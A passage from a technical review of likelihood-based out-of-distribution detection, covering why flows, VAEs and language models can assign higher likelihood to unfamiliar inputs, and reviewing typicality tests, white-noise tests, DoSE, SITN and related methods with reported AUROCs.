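Their other reason is that the columns of a table depend on each other less than pixels do. A table may combine age, blood pressure and occupation, while neighbouring pixels are measurements of the same kind and usually have similar values. They quantify this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of coordinates. The ratio is about 2% for MNIST, below 0.5% for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and between 39% and 81% for four tabular datasets they list.

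This need not contradict the earlier finding that a low intrinsic dimension makes a density easier to estimate. Kim and colleagues rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' argument that strong correlations between neighbouring pixels lead a flow to learn local patterns instead of the image's content. Unfamiliar photographs contain similar local patterns, so the flow can fit its training images well and still score unfamiliar ones as familiar.

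There is little direct evidence for the correlation argument. Among the 28 datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below one-half. To interpret that figure, we need the same percentage for the other 19 datasets, because most tables might have a ratio below one-half regardless of how the flow ranked. Images and tables also differ in many ways besides this ratio, including the type of flow that researchers normally use.

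### How far the tabular result reaches

The main reason for caution is how the settings were chosen. For each method, Kim and colleagues used the single configuration with the highest mean AUROC across all 47 datasets, so the choice used the test anomalies. This leaves much less room for overfitting than choosing a separate configuration for each dataset, but a developer who has no anomalies to tune on should still expect somewhat lower scores, and the ranking of the methods could change too. In an earlier comparison by Škvára and colleagues, which Nalisnick and colleagues cite, variational autoencoders beat nearest-neighbour distances only when known outliers were available for choosing the settings.

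The flow was also a simple one, a 2015 design called NICE. It leaves volume unchanged, so its score amounts to a distance from the centre of the Gaussian after a learned transformation. Two flows with more flexible designs did worse. RealNVP scored lower than NICE on every overall measure, and MAF had a lower AUROC than NICE on five of the seven datasets on which MAF trained stably. The good result therefore applies to NICE in particular.

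Even this flow failed in an artificial test. Kim and colleagues trained it on 10,000 samples from one Gaussian and tested it against another with the same spread but a different mean. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the dimension rose into the thousands, although the exact density would have given samples from the training Gaussian a higher likelihood on average. When they swapped the two Gaussians, the AUROC was 1 in most cases. The decline also disappeared when they used a different activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside the network. They did not see this failure on real data, but it shows that a flow can fail to separate data that the true density would separate.

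They also leave out some kinds of table, such as measurements of gene activity, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns. That makes these tables more like images than like a typical ADBench dataset, so we can learn little about them from the results.

The likelihood can also be uninformative without being reversed. Kim and colleagues tested the flow on text embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained network computes for each passage. The AUROC was 0.76 on a set of news articles, 0.62 on Amazon reviews and 0.50 on IMDB film reviews. The other deep methods also scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on the film reviews, so these embeddings probably contain little information that distinguishes the anomalous reviews.

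### Text: unfamiliar topics and unfamiliar style

A language model is an autoregressive model that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Long passages have lower probabilities because they have more tokens, which would make them look novel just for being long. Researchers therefore usually use perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

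*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compares two kinds of unfamiliar text, those with a semantic shift and those with a background shift. A semantic shift introduces new classes, such as new categories of news. A background shift changes the style or setting but keeps the same classes, as when a model trained on film reviews is given restaurant reviews, which can also be positive or negative. The distinction comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which divides an input into background and semantic parts.

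They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the familiar texts and used its perplexity as the novelty score. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same texts and used low confidence as the score. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories of news | 36 other categories | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry | Ten other classes | 0.75 | 0.89 |
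| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Perplexity did worse than classifier confidence on both tests with new classes. On the twelve tests with a changed background, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and it did better than confidence on eleven. Arora and colleagues explain that a classifier responds mainly to the features that separate its classes, while the likelihood depends on every word.

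The experiment doesn't cleanly separate topic from style, because film and restaurant reviews also differ in subject. Perplexity might be better described as detecting changes that affect many words. All the news articles came from the same publication, so a new category probably changes a few subject words but not the general style. This resembles the earlier example, in which a shift in every coordinate was easy to detect but a shift in one coordinate was lost among the others.

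Perplexity also missed clear differences between texts. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from both familiar and unfamiliar texts. It separated IMDB from Yelp perfectly, while perplexity reached only 0.78 with IMDB as the familiar set. The classifier reached only 0.72 on the news categories, so the difficulty with that pair is not specific to perplexity.

Perplexity had an AUROC of at least 0.5 in all fourteen tests. But Arora and colleagues found that repetitive text resembles the constant image. Repetition greatly increases a passage's probability, because a language model can easily predict a phrase it has just seen. Repetitive text can therefore look very familiar even if nothing like it occurs in the training data.

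Their GPT-2 models had at most 345 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. More recent evidence is indirect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that perplexity correlates strongly with how often a statement's short word sequences occur in the training data. This supports using perplexity to measure how familiar the wording is, but a new idea expressed in common phrases could still score as familiar.

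*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) argues that perplexity reflects more than style. Scientific papers with high perplexity more often used terms associated with new methods and unexpected findings. But new ideas often bring new vocabulary, so this could also mean that perplexity mainly measures wording.

In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), the writing less typical of a human had the higher likelihood. Three AI systems rewrote personal narratives, and GPT-2 was used to score the originals and the rewrites. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, and the rewrites had 17.7, 20.7 and 21.8. A detector that flags high perplexity would therefore tend to accept the rewrites more readily than the originals. GPT-2 had no special training on personal narratives, so this is not a direct test of novelty detection, but it shows that a change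 of style can raise the likelihood as well as lower it.

### What an explanation has to account for

Autoregressive models, variational autoencoders, flows and diffusion models all give SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, so a fault in one architecture can't explain the reversal. Dimension alone can't explain it either, because the reversal persists in images reduced to 30 numbers and is absent from a table with 1,555 columns.

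Any explanation of these failures has to predict which unfamiliar images get high likelihoods and which get low ones. Models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN, to most blurred or low-contrast images and, above all, to uniform grey than to CIFAR-10 images, but they give noise a very low likelihood. Training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10 instead turns one of the worst results into one of the best, so the explanation has to involve how the two datasets are related, not just how unfamiliar one of them is.

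## Can the likelihood be high where samples almost never fall?

The likelihood can be high where samples almost never fall, even in a standard high-dimensional Gaussian. If models of images behave the same way, a model could fit its training photographs well and still give a plain grey square a higher likelihood than any photograph.

### The Gaussian shell

Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The log-density at a point depends only on its distance r from the centre:

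ln p(x) = −r²/2 − (d/2) ln 2π

A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Three things follow:

- Samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, and about 99.5% of them lie between 53.4 and 57.4.
- The log-density at the centre is 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats higher than a sample's average. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)
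- The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so the centre is 39 standard deviations above the average.

Samples therefore almost never fall near the centre, where the density is highest, because there is so little volume there. A thin shell at radius 27.7 has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than an equally thin shell at radius 55.4, but its volume is about 10⁹²⁴ times smaller, so it holds only about 10⁻⁴²⁴ times as much probability. A detector that flags low density and accepts 95% of samples flags only points more than about 56.6 from the centre, so it accepts the centre itself.

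In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed that the failures on images have the same cause. They describe a Gaussian centred on a uniform grey image. That image has the highest density, but the samples never look plain grey. Similarly, their Fashion-MNIST model never generated the solid black image it rated most likely, and their CIFAR-10 model never generated house numbers.

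A single Gaussian shell cannot produce likelihood gaps as large as those in the 2018 experiments. When a Gaussian is fitted to data by maximum likelihood, the log-density of the training examples averages exactly d/2 nats below the peak, or 0.72 bits per dimension, whatever the covariance. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images an average log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images, and gave uniform grey images one 2.875 bits higher. Both gaps exceed 0.72, so the flow's density must vary much more than a Gaussian's does.

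### The typical set

The typical set makes the idea of a shell more general. For a distribution with entropy H (the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples) and a tolerance ε, the typical set contains every input x with

|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For a batch of inputs, the average negative log-likelihood replaces −ln p(x). For the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |r² − d| ≤ ε. A tolerance of 78 nats gives a shell between radii 54.0 and 56.8, which contains about 95% of the samples and excludes the centre.

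For a long enough sequence of independent draws from one distribution, the typical set holds nearly all the probability, however small the tolerance. This is a classical theorem in information theory. A single Gaussian sample counts as such a sequence because its 3,072 coordinates are independent, but a photograph does not, because its pixels depend on one another.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues wrote that they knew of concentration results for only two broader classes. One is log-concave distributions, whose log-density curves downward everywhere, which rules out separate clusters. The other is stationary ergodic processes, sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout and can be estimated from any one long stretch. Photographs don't belong to either class.

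Without such a guarantee, the typical set can contain almost none of the data. Suppose half the samples come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 2, both centred at zero in 3,072 dimensions. The average negative log-likelihoods of the two groups differ by 3,072 × ln 2 ≈ 2,129 nats. The entropy is midway between these averages, about 1,065 nats from each, while the negative log-likelihood has a standard deviation of only 39 nats within each group. A typical set with a tolerance of 78 nats therefore contains practically no samples. It does contain points about 72 from the centre, between the two thin shells at about 55 and 111 where nearly all the samples lie.

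A set of photographs of both plain and cluttered scenes might show a milder version of this. When Bomatter and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the images with the highest and lowest likelihoods both came from CIFAR-10. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice among the many sets that hold nearly all the probability.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. It works on a batch of M inputs, all of which are assumed to be familiar or all unfamiliar:

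1. Estimate the entropy by averaging the model's negative log-likelihood over the training images.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out familiar images. For each batch, record how far its average negative log-likelihood lies from the estimated entropy.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these deviations.
4. Flag a new batch if its average deviates by more than the threshold in either direction.

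In theory, the test should use the entropy of the model's own distribution, which developers could estimate from images the model generates. The researchers tried this, and it usually did worse than using training images. With a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the version based on generated images detected no batches from NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, even with 25 images per batch. The version based on training images detected all of them. In practice, the test therefore measures whether a batch's likelihoods resemble those of the training data, which is a weaker check than the one in the theory.

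Larger batches help because averaging the log-likelihoods of M inputs divides the standard deviation by √M. Suppose novel inputs have log-likelihoods that are on average one standard deviation higher than those of familiar inputs, with the same bell-shaped spread. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a two-sided test detects about 6% of single novel inputs, 12% of pairs, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25.

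The real results follow a similar pattern. This table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged using Glow, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

| Trained on | OOD images | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
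| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Batches don't help when the average likelihoods are nearly the same. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the estimated entropy than the average for the CelebA test images, so no threshold could separate them.

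The result also depends on the model. Given batches of 25 images from either Fashion-MNIST or NotMNIST, the test detected every NotMNIST batch when it used Glow or a variational autoencoder, but only 1% of them when it used PixelCNN.

In the same paper, an ordinary t-test for a difference in average likelihood flagged 44% of SVHN pairs, about as many as the typicality test's 42%. This weakens the case for the Gaussian shell as the explanation, since most of the benefit seems to come from averaging likelihoods and checking for averages that are too high as well as too low.

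The other comparison was with a test that measures how far the flow's transformed images lie from the shell of radius √d. This test applies the Gaussian argument most directly, but with 25 images per batch it caught only 35% of SVHN batches and no MNIST batches. One possible reason, which the paper takes from Choi and Jang, is that training does not guarantee that a flow's transformed images follow a Gaussian.

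### Typicality on single inputs

A novelty detector usually has to judge each input alone. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a bound that shows why this is harder. If the data follow p and the model's density is q, the probability that a familiar batch of M inputs falls outside the typical set is at most

[KL(p‖q)² + Var(ln q) / M] / ε²

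The divergence is the average error of the model's log-likelihood, and the variance is its spread over familiar inputs. Maximum-likelihood training reduces the divergence but does not directly reduce the variance, and averaging cannot reduce the variance when there is only one input.

For single images, the typicality score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the training average. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN varies widely. Morningstar and colleagues obtained 0.87 with Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.79 with a continuous flow. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* reports 0.74 for its best diffusion model, which fits CIFAR-10 far better than Glow does, at 2.35 bits per dimension. All three scores beat the one-sided likelihood, but none is close to the result for batches of ten.

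Scoring deviations in both directions can also make detection worse. With the continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of CelebA faces overlap with those of the training images but cluster more tightly around the average. The faces therefore look more typical than CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the plain likelihood.

### The white-noise test

If the typicality test fails on single images, either the model describes the data inaccurately or the test discards useful information from a good model. Wang and colleagues argued for the second explanation and built a test that uses more of the information.

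Their test treats an image as a sequence of 3,072 values:

1. A model predicts each value from the earlier ones. The difference between the actual and predicted value is the residual, which they scale to a variance of 1 over familiar images.
2. For familiar images, good predictions leave residuals that are uncorrelated with each other, which statisticians call white noise. In an unfamiliar image, the predictions may leave some structure behind.
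3. For each lag l, the test multiplies every residual by the one l places later and averages the products. This gives the autocorrelation ρ_l.
4. The novelty score is Q = d Σ ρ_l², a statistic that Box and Pierce published in 1970.

For 32 by 32 colour images, they use only lags that are multiples of 96, because a pixel's values are 96 places from those of the pixel directly below it. Other lags mostly add noise.

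This test detects autocorrelation more easily in high dimensions. For white noise, each squared autocorrelation averages about 1/d, so each lag adds about 1 to Q. A real autocorrelation of only 0.1 adds about 31 when d = 3,072.

The test can also catch inputs that lie exactly on the Gaussian shell. Suppose the residuals alternate between 1 and −1. Their squares add up to exactly d, so a test based on distance from the centre rates them as typical. But the sequence is predictable, with an autocorrelation of 1 at lag 2. Wang and colleagues give a similar example.

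They compared four scores:

- The one-sided likelihood flags only low values.
- The two-sided likelihood flags values far from the familiar median, which makes it a single-input typicality test.
- The ratio corrects the likelihood for how well a standard image compressor shrinks the image.
- The white-noise test uses Q.

They used deep autoregressive models, variational autoencoders (VAEs) with 64 or 512 latent variables, and a linear model. The linear model predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, which is equivalent to fitting one Gaussian to all the images. For the VAEs, the white-noise test applies a linear model to the difference between the image and the VAE's reconstruction of it. Each column heading gives the training set and then the OOD set, and the entries are AUROCs for single images.

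| Model and score | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | CelebA, SVHN | Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, one-sided | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Autoregressive, two-sided | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Autoregressive, ratio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Autoregressive, white noise | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
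| VAE (64), one-sided | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| VAE (64), two-sided | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| VAE (64), ratio | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| VAE (64), white noise | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| VAE (512), one-sided | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| VAE (512), two-sided | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| VAE (512), ratio | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
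| VAE (512), white noise | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Linear, one-sided | 0.77 | **0.02** | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Linear, two-sided | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Linear, white noise | 0.67 | **0.95** | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The white-noise test has the best average rank for every model and never falls below 0.5. The ratio falls below 0.5 twice and the two-sided likelihood once.

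### What a fitted Gaussian reveals about the benchmarks

The linear model's AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.02 with the likelihood and 0.95 with the white-noise test, come from the same fitted Gaussian and the same residuals for each image. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the squared residuals, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean image. The AUROC of 0.02 means that SVHN's house numbers almost always lie closer to that mean than CIFAR-10 images do. The white-noise test instead uses the correlations between residuals, which are much stronger in the house numbers.

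A mean and a covariance matrix are therefore enough to produce the reversal, without a neural network. They also contain enough information to tell the two datasets apart. A Gaussian can't represent what a horse or a digit is, so an AUROC of 0.95 on this pair is no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content.

Wang and colleagues then built harder comparisons, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100, minus all vehicles and all animals except insects, as the OOD set. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of images, so they should differ less in texture. The linear white-noise test fell to 0.60, and the autoregressive version to 0.58. The VAE versions still reached 0.84 and 0.80, although the VAE likelihoods scored only 0.51 and 0.59. This suggests that VAEs learn something about content that their likelihoods don't reflect.

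That advantage did not carry over to images from BigGAN, an image generator, where the OOD images came from two ImageNet classes and the familiar images were blends of those classes. The one-sided likelihood ranked the images at least as well as the white-noise test did for every model except the linear one. Wang and colleagues concluded that developers may do best to design a test for each problem, using what they know about the likely outliers.

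They also checked whether a correct density would give outliers a low likelihood. They trained other models on 80,000 images generated by a VAE, whose density they could approximate. To make outliers, they set half of the VAE's latent variables to zero, which moves the latent vector towards the centre of the Gaussian. As the shell argument predicts, the VAE's own density was higher for these outliers than for ordinary samples.

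PixelCNN++ reproduced this difference fairly well. An energy-based model, a network that gives the log-density up to an unknown constant, separated the two groups much less than it should have. Earlier work had found that such models sometimes give SVHN a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, which looked like an advantage. This experiment suggests that the lower likelihood could come partly from errors in the models' density estimates.

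### Several statistics at once

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, and unusual values of the two can cancel out. Suppose familiar images have a Gaussian term near −100 and a volume term near 50, while novel ones have terms near −130 and 80. Both groups then have a log-likelihood near −50, so no test on the total can separate them, but a test on either term could.

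Density of states estimation (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, checks the terms separately. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts the configurations of a system that share a given value, such as the same energy. For Glow, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the log-likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term for every training image.
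2. Fit a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to each of the three lists.
3. For a new image, look up the density of each of its three values, and add the negative logarithms to get the novelty score.

Kernel estimates work well here because each one models the density of a single statistic. For VAEs, the method uses five statistics, including the reconstruction term and the divergence between the encoder's output distribution and the standard Gaussian. Another version replaces the kernel estimates with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together.

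Bomatter and colleagues go further and leave the likelihood out altogether. Their 2026 method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), looks at the point z to which a continuous flow maps an image. If the image is familiar and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 coordinates of z should look like independent draws from a bell curve. SITN checks two properties:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the coordinates and measures how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.
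- The power spectrum shows how strongly z varies at each spatial frequency. For white noise, the standard deviation of the spectrum equals its mean, so their ratio is 1. Regular patterns in z push the ratio above 1.

SITN converts each result to its percentile among held-out familiar images and takes the higher of the two as the novelty score. The spectrum check is closely related to the white-noise test, because the power spectrum and the autocorrelations contain the same information.

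DoSE and SITN work on single inputs. The table compares their AUROCs with those of the typicality score. Morningstar and colleagues used Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues reran the older methods on their own flow.

| Trained on | OOD images | Typicality (Morningstar) | DoSE (Morningstar) | Typicality (Bomatter) | DoSE (Bomatter) | SITN (Bomatter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
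| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

DoSE beats typicality in every row of both sets of experiments. But its AUROC was much lower in the later experiments, except with SVHN as the training set, where it hardly changed. Differences in how the researchers resized the faces could explain part of the drop for CelebA, but not the drop from 0.973 to 0.802 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because the images in both of those datasets are already 32 by 32 pixels. The choice of flow probably matters a good deal, so the original figures may not hold for a new model.

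Some of the original results also suggest that DoSE responds to low-level traces in the images. With a model trained on CelebA, the support-vector version detected mirrored CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.985, even though a mirrored face is still an ordinary face. The same test on mirrored CIFAR-10 images gave 0.502. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, both versions reached only 0.57 when detecting CIFAR-100 images.

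SITN was also best at detecting artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 19 kinds of damage, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Its lowest score was 0.60, for reduced contrast. It was slightly worse than plain likelihood at detecting added noise.

SITN's main known fault is that its flow fails to turn large uniform areas into noise, even in familiar images, so it flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The theory also has a gap. A perfect flow guarantees that unfamiliar images as a group don't follow a Gaussian after the transformation, but any one of them can still be mapped to a point that looks like ordinary noise.

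### Why one number is never enough

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a limit on every test that reduces an input to a single numerical score. If many different inputs share the same score, at least two other distributions have exactly the same distribution of scores as the training distribution, so the test flags their samples no more often than familiar ones. They construct these distributions by changing how often each input occurs among those with the same score, while keeping the overall distribution of scores fixed.

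If we split samples from the Gaussian by the sign of their first coordinate, each half has the same distribution of distances from the centre as the whole, and so the same distributions of likelihoods and typicality scores. Neither score can distinguish the halves from each other or from the full Gaussian.

Their method, DISC, therefore takes many measurements from a diffusion model. It adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove the noise step by step, and compares the results with the input at several noise levels. One comparison measures structural similarity, and another uses a trained network to estimate how similar two images look to people. With a model trained on butterflies, structural similarity separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from familiar ones, while the perceptual measure changed more sharply for CIFAR images.

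DISC works on single inputs. Jaziri and colleagues report that it matches or beats leading detectors on images and tables, and that it can identify the kind of shift. This could be useful because a developer might discard a corrupted image but retrain the system on a new class. However, the proof still applies to a list of statistics as long as different inputs can produce the same list. Adding statistics makes a detector miss fewer novelties, but it will still miss some.

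### Batch tests with probabilistic circuits

The newest of these methods, presented in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026), still needs batches. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a density model that combines simple one-variable distributions by multiplying them and taking weighted averages. Every node of the circuit is a distribution over some of the variables, so the circuit gives many likelihoods for each input instead of one.

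Their test averages these node likelihoods over a batch and measures how far the results are from the averages the circuit predicts. They can calculate the predicted averages and the threshold from the circuit, without held-out data. The method currently handles only discrete variables.

They trained circuits on one class from each of five tabular datasets and used the other classes as OOD inputs. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, they measured these detection rates:

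| Inputs per batch | Circuit test | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.608 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.851 |

The circuit test is useless on single inputs, where it flags 4.0% of novel inputs and 3.7% of familiar ones. The figure for ten inputs is uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives 0.369 for what appears to be the same setting. The typicality test may have been at a disadvantage, because Bhumika K and colleagues gave it reference samples from the circuit rather than training data, a choice that usually did worse in the 2019 experiments.

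Very large batches create a different problem, because the tests then also pick up the model's own errors. With 1,000 familiar inputs per batch, the circuit test raised false alarms on 17.8% of batches and the typicality test on 75.3%. On black-and-white MNIST digits, the circuit test's false-alarm rate at this batch size was again 17.8% for images of 7 by 7 pixels but 82.3% at the full 28 by 28. The circuit fits the larger images less accurately, and with a large enough batch the test mistakes even a small misfit for novelty.

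## Does the likelihood mostly measure how simple an input is?

For photographs, the likelihood largely measures how simple the image is. When models trained on CIFAR-10 rank images by likelihood, the size of each image's compressed file predicts most of the ranking. Researchers have traced this to pixel variance, dataset entropy and the local patterns that networks learn. Most of the resulting fixes estimate how simple an input is and correct its likelihood accordingly.

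### Smaller variance gives a higher likelihood

As earlier examples showed, even an exactly correct Gaussian density can give novel inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones if the novel inputs vary less. For a standard Gaussian, the log-density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. When inputs also have mean zero, their average ‖x‖² is the sum of their coordinates' variances, so a smaller total variance gives a higher average log-density.

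Shrinking every familiar sample to 0.9 of its distance from the mean lowers the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 0.81, so the average log-likelihood rises by d(1 − 0.81)/2, or about 292 nats when d = 3,072. The log-likelihoods of the original samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so almost every shrunken sample has a higher likelihood than almost every original. In a photograph, the same shrinking would only slightly reduce the contrast.

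Nalisnick and colleagues extended this argument to other densities in their 2018 paper. They approximated the model's log-density near the mean with a second-order expansion, which is like fitting a parabola in many dimensions. If the familiar distribution P and the novel distribution Q have the same mean, then

E_Q[ln p(x)] − E_P[ln p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{C (Σ_Q − Σ_P)}

Here C is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p at the mean, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of Q and P, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a standard Gaussian, C is minus the identity matrix, which gives the result above. More generally, if the log-density curves downwards in every direction and Q varies less than P in every direction, Q has the higher average likelihood.

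They then applied the formula to the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the difference becomes

(1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

where σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian and the three α values depend on the network's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance between the two datasets in each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. CIFAR-10 has variances of 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, and SVHN has 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. SVHN's total is 18% lower, so its spread is about 0.91 times that of CIFAR-10, much like the shrunken samples above.

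Because the α values are squared, the difference is positive whatever the weights are. This agrees with the finding that SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training and in the average of five models. The analysis also correctly predicts that a model trained on ImageNet will give SVHN the highest likelihood and ImageNet the lowest, since ImageNet's pixels vary more than those of either CIFAR dataset and SVHN's vary least.

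Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the effect of variance directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey (128). This raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, as reducing contrast did in the later tests with damaged photographs.

The analysis explains the direction of the gap better than its size. Shrinking the Gaussian samples to 0.9 produces a gap of only 0.14 bits per dimension, while the ordinary Glow gave a gap of 1.075. The assumption of equal means is also rough, since the two datasets' means differ by as much as almost 38 of the 256 levels. In the standard-Gaussian version of the argument, a difference that large would lower the likelihood about twice as much as SVHN's smaller variance raises it, so the argument holds only if most of the differences are much smaller. The derivation also leaves out how the shift in each coupling layer depends on the rest of the image,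 which gives the flow much of its flexibility.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, object that the expansion amounts to treating the model as a single Gaussian, even though a dataset like Fashion-MNIST contains separate clusters of shoes, trousers and bags. They replaced the flow's Gaussian with several Gaussians placed far apart and assigned each group of similar training images to one of them.

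The method worked on a simple case. With Glow trained on only trousers and sneakers, the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, and the digits no longer received a higher likelihood than the clothing. Less varied training data can't fully explain the improvement, because models with a single Gaussian gave the digits only 1,792 when trained on just the trousers and 1,595 when trained on just the sneakers. But the method had little effect when they trained Glow on clusters of similar photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, and they suspect that even these clusters were too varied.

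### The entropy of the incoming data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general explanation, which doesn't require equal means or a Gaussian shape. Take inputs from a distribution with density q and score them with a model whose density is p. Since −ln p equals ln(q/p) − ln q, averaging over the inputs gives

E_Q[−ln p(x)] = KL(Q‖p) + H(Q)

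Kim and colleagues' argument about tables used the same two quantities for a perfect model. Here the divergence measures how badly the model fits the incoming inputs, while the entropy doesn't depend on the model. If the entropy is low enough, the average negative log-likelihood can be low even when the fit is bad.

In the published figures for Glow, the flow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN images, and a flow trained on SVHN needs 2.057. Both figures include the entropy of SVHN, so the difference of about 1,020 bits per image comes entirely from the divergences. The CIFAR-10 flow's divergence from SVHN must be at least that large, but the total is still low because SVHN has low entropy.

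Low entropy may not be the only reason. The best model in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* needs 2.35 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, so the entropy of CIFAR-10 can't be much higher than that. Glow needs 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10 test images, and at least 1.1 of those must come from its poor fit to the distribution it was trained on, which is as large as the gap between the two datasets. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much each term contributes, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

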